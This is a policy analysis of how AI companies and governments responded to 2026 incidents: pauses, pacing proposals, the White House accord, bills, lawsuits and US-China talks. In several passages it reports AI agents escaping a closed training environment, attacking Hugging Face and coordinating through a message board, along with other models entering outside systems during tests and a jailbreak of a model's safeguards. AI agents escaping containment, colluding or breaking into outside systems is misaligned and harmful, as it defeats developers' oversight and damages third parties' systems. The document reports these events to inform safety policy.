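Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." As Berkowitz points out, Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so Musk had some reason to agree.

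David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that companies were already free to slow down. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to train its next model that autumn, and both later waited. But in the earlier example of two developers, each was also free to wait, at a cost of $330 million. Amodei was asking for an arrangement that would reduce that cost to $60 million each. Two companies that agreed to slow down might also break antitrust law, a risk that neither runs by waiting alone.

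Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that such a body's inspectors would need access to the companies and the backing of an insurer and a regulator, as INPO's inspectors had. AI companies have begun to offer access through embedded evaluators, but they have no equivalent insurer or regulator.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggest limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman had taken a similar position at the UN Security Council, where he said developers should defer training unless they could make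 an "extremely strong case" for human control, as EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026) reported.

Amodei would therefore mainly limit how fast AI improves, while OpenAI would limit how far it can improve before a company has to prove something. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

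Two companies can't agree to stop at the same point without a shared way to measure it. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is easy to calculate, but the score depends on the text, and a model does better on text it saw in training. Companies would probably need an outsider to test every model on text that none of the models had seen. Even then, a good score would not show whether a model was likely to break into other people's computers.

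### Pauses and other costly measures

Besides writing essays, the companies took more expensive measures, several of which concern two stages of building a model. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Agents learn many of their practical skills at that stage, and can do damage if they reach the internet.

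| Company | Measure | Date and duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Froze some research after the attack on Hugging Face | July; it restarted projects one at a time |
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its newest models | August; two weeks for some of the work, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI | Withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September; it released GPT-6.2 about seven weeks later |
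| OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | From 25 September, until it was confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic | Suspended live internet access in all internal evaluations | Announced 9 October |
| Anthropic | Delayed pre-training of its next frontier model | From November to at least January |
| Anthropic | Moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work | Announced 30 November |
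| Anthropic | Began waiting before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Announced 30 November; 14 days for each model |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the August pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. OpenAI also extended automated monitoring across its training and evaluations, and expected this to add about 20% to the cost of the monitored computing.

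That 20% is a rare published estimate of part of an alignment tax. It comes from Liu (刘, 2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI would have to spend about $20 million more for every $100 million of computing it monitors. That is a lot of money, but OpenAI can pay it without delaying a model's release. How much a company would lose by pausing depends mostly on what rivals do in the meantime, and neither company has published an estimate of that loss.

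OpenAI's September pause began within hours of its disclosure about the government websites. Condon calls it the company's second pause in three months, after one in July. In its November post, OpenAI linked the September pause to an agent that had escaped from a closed training environment, and said that pausing had come "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI was in a poor financial position to slow down. Its revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Liu cites reports that some shareholders were disappointed, since Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. Although it was behind in revenue, OpenAI paused first, probably because the worst accident had happened in its own systems. Roussel and colleagues' model would suggest the opposite order, with the company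 in front slowing down first and the one behind continuing to race.

Anthropic's delay was different because no accident prompted it. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the staff who moved to safety projects came from the teams that normally advance the frontier. Anthropic gives up more this way than it would have by hiring 100 new safety researchers, because it also takes people away from making the models more capable.

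EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay covers pre-training but not the rest of Anthropic's research and development. Existing products stay on sale. Engineers can keep designing the next model, and may start pre-training in January with better plans and more chips than they would have had in November. NASA made similar use of its pause after the Apollo fire.

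The 14-day wait is even smaller. If Anthropic finished a frontier model every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of each cycle, and researchers could presumably keep using the previous model meanwhile. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei regards the wait as an experiment and only a small first step towards a speed limit. The wait may be most useful for showing that a company can work under such a rule.

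Neither company made its pause depend on the other's, so each made the larger of the two sacrifices in the earlier example, waiting while its rival was free to go ahead, but for weeks rather than three months. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asked whether anyone else would follow. No other frontier developer promised a matching delay in the first days after the announcement.

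### Whether development slowed

The products on sale in November showed no sign of a slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was already out. On 20 November, METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person.

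Figures like these would look much the same whether or not the companies had begun to slow down. Developers spend months on pre-training, reinforcement learning and testing before they release a model, so they probably began work on the models released in November before the July attack. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, and that the pause would affect later ones. Astra, the model at the centre of the August pause, was available by September. Any effect of Anthropic's delay would appear only when the postponed model was due, probably well into 2027.

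Even then, the effect would be hard to see. At METR's rate of doubling, a six-week delay makes the longest task a model can manage on any given date about a quarter shorter than it would otherwise have been. METR's estimates for individual models are usually too uncertain to show a difference of that size. A company would have to wait several months, or repeat short delays with every new model, to change the trend noticeably.

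Some of the clearest evidence that competition continued comes from what the companies told investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), was presenting its potential market as worth $30 trillion. Yang thought the August pause might affect OpenAI's plans for a share offering. A company that sells shares on the promise of rapid growth will find it harder to pause later, because its managers will have to explain every delay to shareholders who bought in expecting that growth.

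Safety spending clearly rose at both companies, but it is not yet clear whether AI development slowed by more than a few weeks. The disadvantage of waiting alone seems not to have shrunk, since no rule or agreement obliges a rival to wait too. If anything, it is probably growing, because a few weeks' lead is worth more when AI systems help to build the next generation. Companies could therefore easily reverse the measures they took in 2026.

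### Why the companies acted

Accidents are the simplest explanation for OpenAI's pauses, which followed trouble in its own systems, in one case within hours. The company had practical reasons to stop. If agents can get out during training, more training gives them more chances to do so, and another break-in could bring more lawsuits. NASA stopped flying crews for much the same reason. However, Yang reports that Altman said no single event was decisive. He cited a series of research results in which models improved faster than expected and showed varying degrees of misalignment.

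The incidents explain less of what Anthropic did. Amodei gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons in September, but said the November delay was not a response to any incident. He had also been worried about speed before July. He opened his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by complaining that political institutions were far too slow for a technology moving this fast. The incidents seem to have given force to something he already wanted, as events did for Teller's hydrogen bomb and the education bill that passed after Sputnik.

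Fudenberg and Koh found that a leader can profit from slowing down briefly if the risk is high enough, which may also help explain Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic led by most measures in November, and its delay was brief. The new facts about AI's speed and the summer's incidents could both have raised its managers' estimate of the risk above that threshold. This explanation would also fit the February policy, which allowed for delay when Anthropic was ahead.

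Staff probably mattered too. More than 1,000 employees of the frontier developers had signed the July statement on pacing, and Coxon resigned three days before Amodei's first essay. Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily a direct reply to Coxon. But frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, and because those researchers can leave for a rival, they have some of the influence that astronauts had over NASA after the fire. Amodei describes using that influence against other companies. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those firms then almost always take more interest in those practices.

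The companies also had reason to expect new laws. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) linked OpenAI's August announcement to Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action, and by September many members of Congress were angry. A company that expects regulation can gain by adopting a measure early, since legislators often base rules on what some firms already do. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first attempt at following the law he was proposing, and the company's head of public policy had called in September for a national law that could block unsafe models.

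Critics think the companies were mainly protecting their businesses. Karpf objected that Amodei was asking for a slower race while winning it, and doubted that the industry should police itself. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Some readers of OpenAI's announcement about its August pause suspected that the pause was marketing, or a respectable excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Liu notes that it is very difficult for outsiders to tell a safety pause from a failed run.

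These charges have some merit. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead. Amodei himself recommends coordinated pacing partly because it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company with billions of dollars in revenue could also meet heavy testing requirements more easily than a start-up could.

Some of the measures do not fit the critics' charge that Anthropic was seeking protection from competition. A company that delays its own pre-training gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Rules that applied only at the frontier would mostly restrict the leaders and leave smaller companies free to catch up. Amodei also opposed using federal law to block stricter state laws or to shield companies from lawsuits, both of which a firm seeking protection would normally want. The critics' case is stronger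 against limits on downloadable models, which would remove cheap competitors without hurting Anthropic.

The companies' motives matter less than whether they would still hold back if it meant a serious loss. So far, the delays have been short enough that a company could accept them for almost any of these reasons. January will be a better test, because Anthropic is due to start pre-training then. If its safety teams needed more time and OpenAI was about to overtake it, a further delay would be very hard to explain as commercial strategy.

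## What governments did after the incidents of 2026

No law made OpenAI or Anthropic pause. The US government's most forceful intervention of the year came in June, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and it dealt with hacking and foreign access rather than with developers losing control of their AI. After July, the White House mostly asked companies for promises. The US and China also agreed on a way to warn each other about AI incidents, while the US continued to restrict China's access to chips.

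### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order told federal agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models were capable enough to need review, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

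*New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) links the order to reports that frontier models could find and exploit security flaws on a large scale. Officials in Washington and Brussels had worried about one such model, Anthropic's Mythos, since its launch in April, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The order closely resembles a Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked on his first day back in office, except that Biden's was mandatory.

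PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that less than two weeks before signing the order, Trump postponed the ceremony for a similar one, with technology executives already gathered at the White House, because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. Alarm about what the models could do led to the order, but fear of losing that lead delayed it and probably helped keep it voluntary.

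Ten days later the government went much further when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

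Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government has not published its order. According to Security Affairs, the letter to Anthropic gave no specific reason. The company understood from conversations that officials believed someone had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". Fable 5 and a second model became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, regardless of what the June order says.

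Banning foreigners from using a model makes sense if the worry is that enemies will misuse it, but does little about a model that acts on its own. The ban also applied to one company, which lost its best products for almost three weeks while its rivals kept selling theirs. The episode gives developers a reason to strengthen their safeguards, but without a published standard, it may also discourage them from disclosing weaknesses.

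Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Other developers now know that they could lose government business if they ask for similar limits.

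### Trump's statements from September to November

The day after Amodei called for pacing, reporters asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays Reuters' account. Trump compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" and said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep the lead. He said that whoever won the AI race "wins". The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not lead efforts to regulate AI safety, and called losing the lead to China a national security threat. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that Trump had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax".

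Trump held the same position when China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington ten days later. He said AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is," as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But by early October his administration had agreed to an AI dialogue with China, signed an accord with AI companies and set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

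In early November Trump told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, at a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he specifically rejected global rules.

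Trump's position changed less than his shift from "hoax" to "guardrails" suggests. He was already recommending guardrails in September, in the same remarks in which he said the critics' fears would not come true. By November he accepted that there was something to manage, but he still judged each safeguard by whether it would make the United States lose its lead. The incidents may not have been the main reason for this change, since he was also in the middle of an election campaign in which AI had become an issue.

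### What the September accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The accord's first deadlines were set two months later. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

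None of this binds the companies. Trump signed an executive order on the same day as the accord, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that it tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" and doesn't change the legal definition of AI. The only new legal duty that day therefore fell on civil servants.

The commitments could still have some force. A company that falsely told investors it had an auditor could be liable under existing securities law, which matters to Anthropic as it prepares to sell shares. Courts sometimes judge whether a company was careless by its industry's own standards, so the January standards might be used in lawsuits. A company might also hesitate to antagonize an administration that has already forced two models off the market.

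Because all six companies promised the same things by the same date, none falls behind the others by complying. But a safety team and an auditor cost little compared with delaying a model. If an auditor advised holding a model back for three months, the company could ignore the advice, and would have the same commercial reasons to do so as before. Unlike the nuclear industry's inspectors, the auditors have no insurer or regulator to back them up.

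### Voters and the bills in Congress

Most Americans wanted more AI regulation well before the incidents. Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025) reported that, in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far.

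Neither question mentioned China. Gallup's respondents accepted slower development in general, but some might have answered differently if it had meant a Chinese lead. Opinion was also already so one-sided that the incidents could not have shifted it much further. They could more easily have changed how much people cared, which neither question measured. A pollster could show a change of mind only by asking the same question again after September.

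The elections of November 2026 are a rougher guide. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* lists their subjects as lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. However, campaign groups that wanted stricter safety rules did well, and the industry's groups did poorly. Members of Congress may therefore fear the industry's money less than before.

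By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stricter state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models did to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

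These proposals matter to competition because they would cover every frontier developer. In the earlier example, a rule covering every developer cut the cost of waiting from $330 million to $60 million.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who must comply | Effect on the cost of being careful alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review under the June order | Voluntary | Nobody | Very little |
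| September accord | Voluntary | Nobody, though six companies have made promises | Slightly lower while all six keep them |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Frontier developers | Lower if the regulator uses its power to block models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Frontier developers | Much lower for delays before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Lower for work inside the company as well |
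| State lawsuits | In court | OpenAI | Lower only if the rulings set a precedent |

The MONITOR Act would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because its rule applies to releases and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test before release. The SAFE AI Act addresses the problem more directly, since evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed that the agents were sharing a message board. The draft's liability rule is also the kind of remedy that Tan recommends, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

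A wait before release and a limit on speed would also affect the contest with China differently. If every American model had to wait three months for approval, customers would always get models three months after laboratories built them, but the delay would not grow, because developers could train the next model in the meantime. A limit on how fast capabilities grow would shrink the American lead further every month, unless China accepted one too. Opponents who say that regulation would let China win the race therefore have a much better argument against a speed limit than against a waiting period.

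Trump would have to sign any of these bills, or two thirds of each house would have to overrule him.

### The suits against OpenAI

Some states sued OpenAI without waiting for Congress to act. Florida sued in June, and eight more state attorneys general sued in October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the attorneys general who sued in October allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They also allege that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". These cases concern a product's effects on its users, and the states could have brought them even if no agent had ever escaped from a test.

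California sued on 16 November over an escape. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state attributes the attack on Hugging Face to inadequate safeguards and says that OpenAI should have foreseen it. If California wins, the ruling would also be a warning to Anthropic, Google and Meta, because their models have entered outside systems during tests too.

Unlike a pause, damages do not depend on what rivals do. OpenAI would owe the same amount whether Anthropic had been careful or careless, so the threat of a suit makes caution more worthwhile even for a developer acting alone. The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the damages. The July attack did little economic harm, and a modest award years later would hardly affect a company that is losing billions of dollars a quarter. Discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, might trouble OpenAI more.

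### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May, before the summer's incidents, that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first discussion took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

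At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their two statements, printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls it AI. The governments also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some analysts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

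The incidents are more likely to have influenced the channel than any other part of the deal. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on it in talks the weekend before the summit. Like the hotline of 1963, it requires few resources and little trust. But the hotline was working within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, while this channel is still largely undefined. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

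A channel between governments also depends on what companies tell them. OpenAI took about a week in July to notice its agents' break-in, so the US government would have had nothing to report to China during that time. The channel would be much more useful if companies had to report incidents, as California requires within 24 hours for the most dangerous ones.

Both governments had promised another session of the dialogue in November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, the session had not yet taken place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one mentions a separate session. According to China, the two governments have held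 one AI discussion within their trade talks, and the regular dialogue may not yet have held a session of its own.

The accounts of Shenzhen also differ about what the leaders decided. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed always to involve humans in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If Bessent is right, the agreement extends one from November 2024, in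 which President Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise would slow the development of AI. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### How China saw the American debate

Chinese state media treated the calls for a slowdown as a way of protecting American companies. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026) quotes Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, calling the proposals a move "to convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". The article says that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares and had recently committed to enormous purchases of computing power. It also quotes David Sacks, who has advised Trump, so the same accusation against Amodei was coming both from people who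 want America to stay ahead and from people who want China to catch up.

Amodei would not deny part of the Global Times article. He wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger", and his plan asks China to accept a permanent second place in return for a safer race. Later events weakened the article's claim that the companies were not really slowing. It appeared on 18 September, a week before OpenAI's second pause and two months before Anthropic delayed its next model. Global Times also has an interest in the matter, because the Communist Party controls it, and the article ends by praising Chinese models that anyone can download.

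China's foreign ministry spoke in more general terms. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Guo later said China would keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

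Chinese officials did not publicly call the break-ins proof that America had a powerful new weapon. Chen presents the break-ins as safety failures and quotes experts who argue that the winner of a race could not escape the risks of what it had built. This is closer to the interpretation that favours restraint, though the same officials may have told the Chinese armed forces something different.

China has its own safety rules. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their models with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. This requirement is closer to the MONITOR Act than anything in American law, and it applies to every company in the market. But officials designed it mainly to control content, and it does not cover research inside a company, where the American incidents happened. In December 2024, 17 Chinese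 companies, including DeepSeek, also promised to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. Scott Singer compares those promises with Western ones in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). A government-backed framework published in September 2025 lists loss of human control among AI's risks, but it is not legally binding.

All of these measures came before the incidents, so they show that China takes some of the risks seriously but not that the incidents made it more careful. Xi's calls for human control have so far required little sacrifice from China.

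### Chips, copying and cheap Chinese models

The US and Chinese governments kept competing while they negotiated about safety. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not inherently illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. One American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

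On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips. The new rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Zeng (曾, 2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that, in the same week, China's foreign ministry criticised "closed and exclusive" circles after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the leaders met.

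The day after the meeting, the Republican chairs of two House committees warned about the use of Chinese models in the United States. Their report, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), says that American businesses, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting these models because they are cheap, good and easy to customise. It recommends keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendation reflects rivalry between states, but the restrictions would also protect American developers that chose to wait from some cheap competition.

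The incidents don't seem to have caused these disputes. Before Trump's visit to Beijing, a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of stealing American AI in an "industrial-scale" campaign, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The new chip rules followed allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia. Beijing calls those allegations groundless. The chairs were responding to the popularity of Chinese models. The two states were competing intensely before July and continued much as before, though they also began to cooperate in a small area.

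### Whether the United States could slow down and stay ahead

Opponents of slowing down can point out that the United States would get little in return. Chinese developers are only some months behind, an American law would not bind them, and there is not yet an agreed way to check whether they were slowing down too. If AI systems are beginning to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months may matter more than it used to, and a country that gave it up might never regain it. Bessent also argued after the Shenzhen summit that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

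Those who want to slow down give two answers. The first, from Amodei, is that a country with a lead can give up some of it. Bessent unintentionally supported this argument in the same interview by saying that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. If that is true, and the export controls work, Chinese developers will find it increasingly hard to keep up, and the United States can be more cautious than he suggested in September, when he said that it could not pause. But Chinese companies have so far built good models with fewer and weaker chips, so a lead in chips does not guarantee a lead in models.

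The other answer is that a lead offers no protection from an accident that would hurt everyone. Chen's Chinese experts and the American paper *The Manhattan Trap* both make versions of this argument. As in the race models, it is a much stronger reason for both countries to slow down together than for either to slow down alone, so its strength depends on whether Beijing would hold back in return.

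The accusations about distillation complicate both positions. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and pauses for a year, and Chinese developers can keep up their present speed as long as they have better American models to copy. They would draw level after eight months. By the end of the year they would be four months ahead if they continued at full speed, or two months ahead if they went half as fast without anything to copy. In either case, a six-month pause would leave the United States two months ahead, and a six-week delay like Anthropic's would leave it six and a half months ahead.

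If distillation is the main reason for China's progress, as an official told Reuters, China would struggle to pull far ahead of the United States during a US pause. A long pause would then be less dangerous than its opponents suggest, though the United States would still lose its lead. Better protection against distillation would also allow more time for safety work, because Chinese developers would close the gap more slowly.

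Short delays, rules about releases, and monitoring of the kind OpenAI has adopted look tolerable under any of these assumptions. A pause of a year or more, or a strict limit on speed, would be risky for the United States unless China agreed to something similar and each side could verify the other's compliance. The two governments have not begun to negotiate such an agreement. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods could be a modest start, since inspectors from both countries would eventually need to agree on what counts as a dangerous model.
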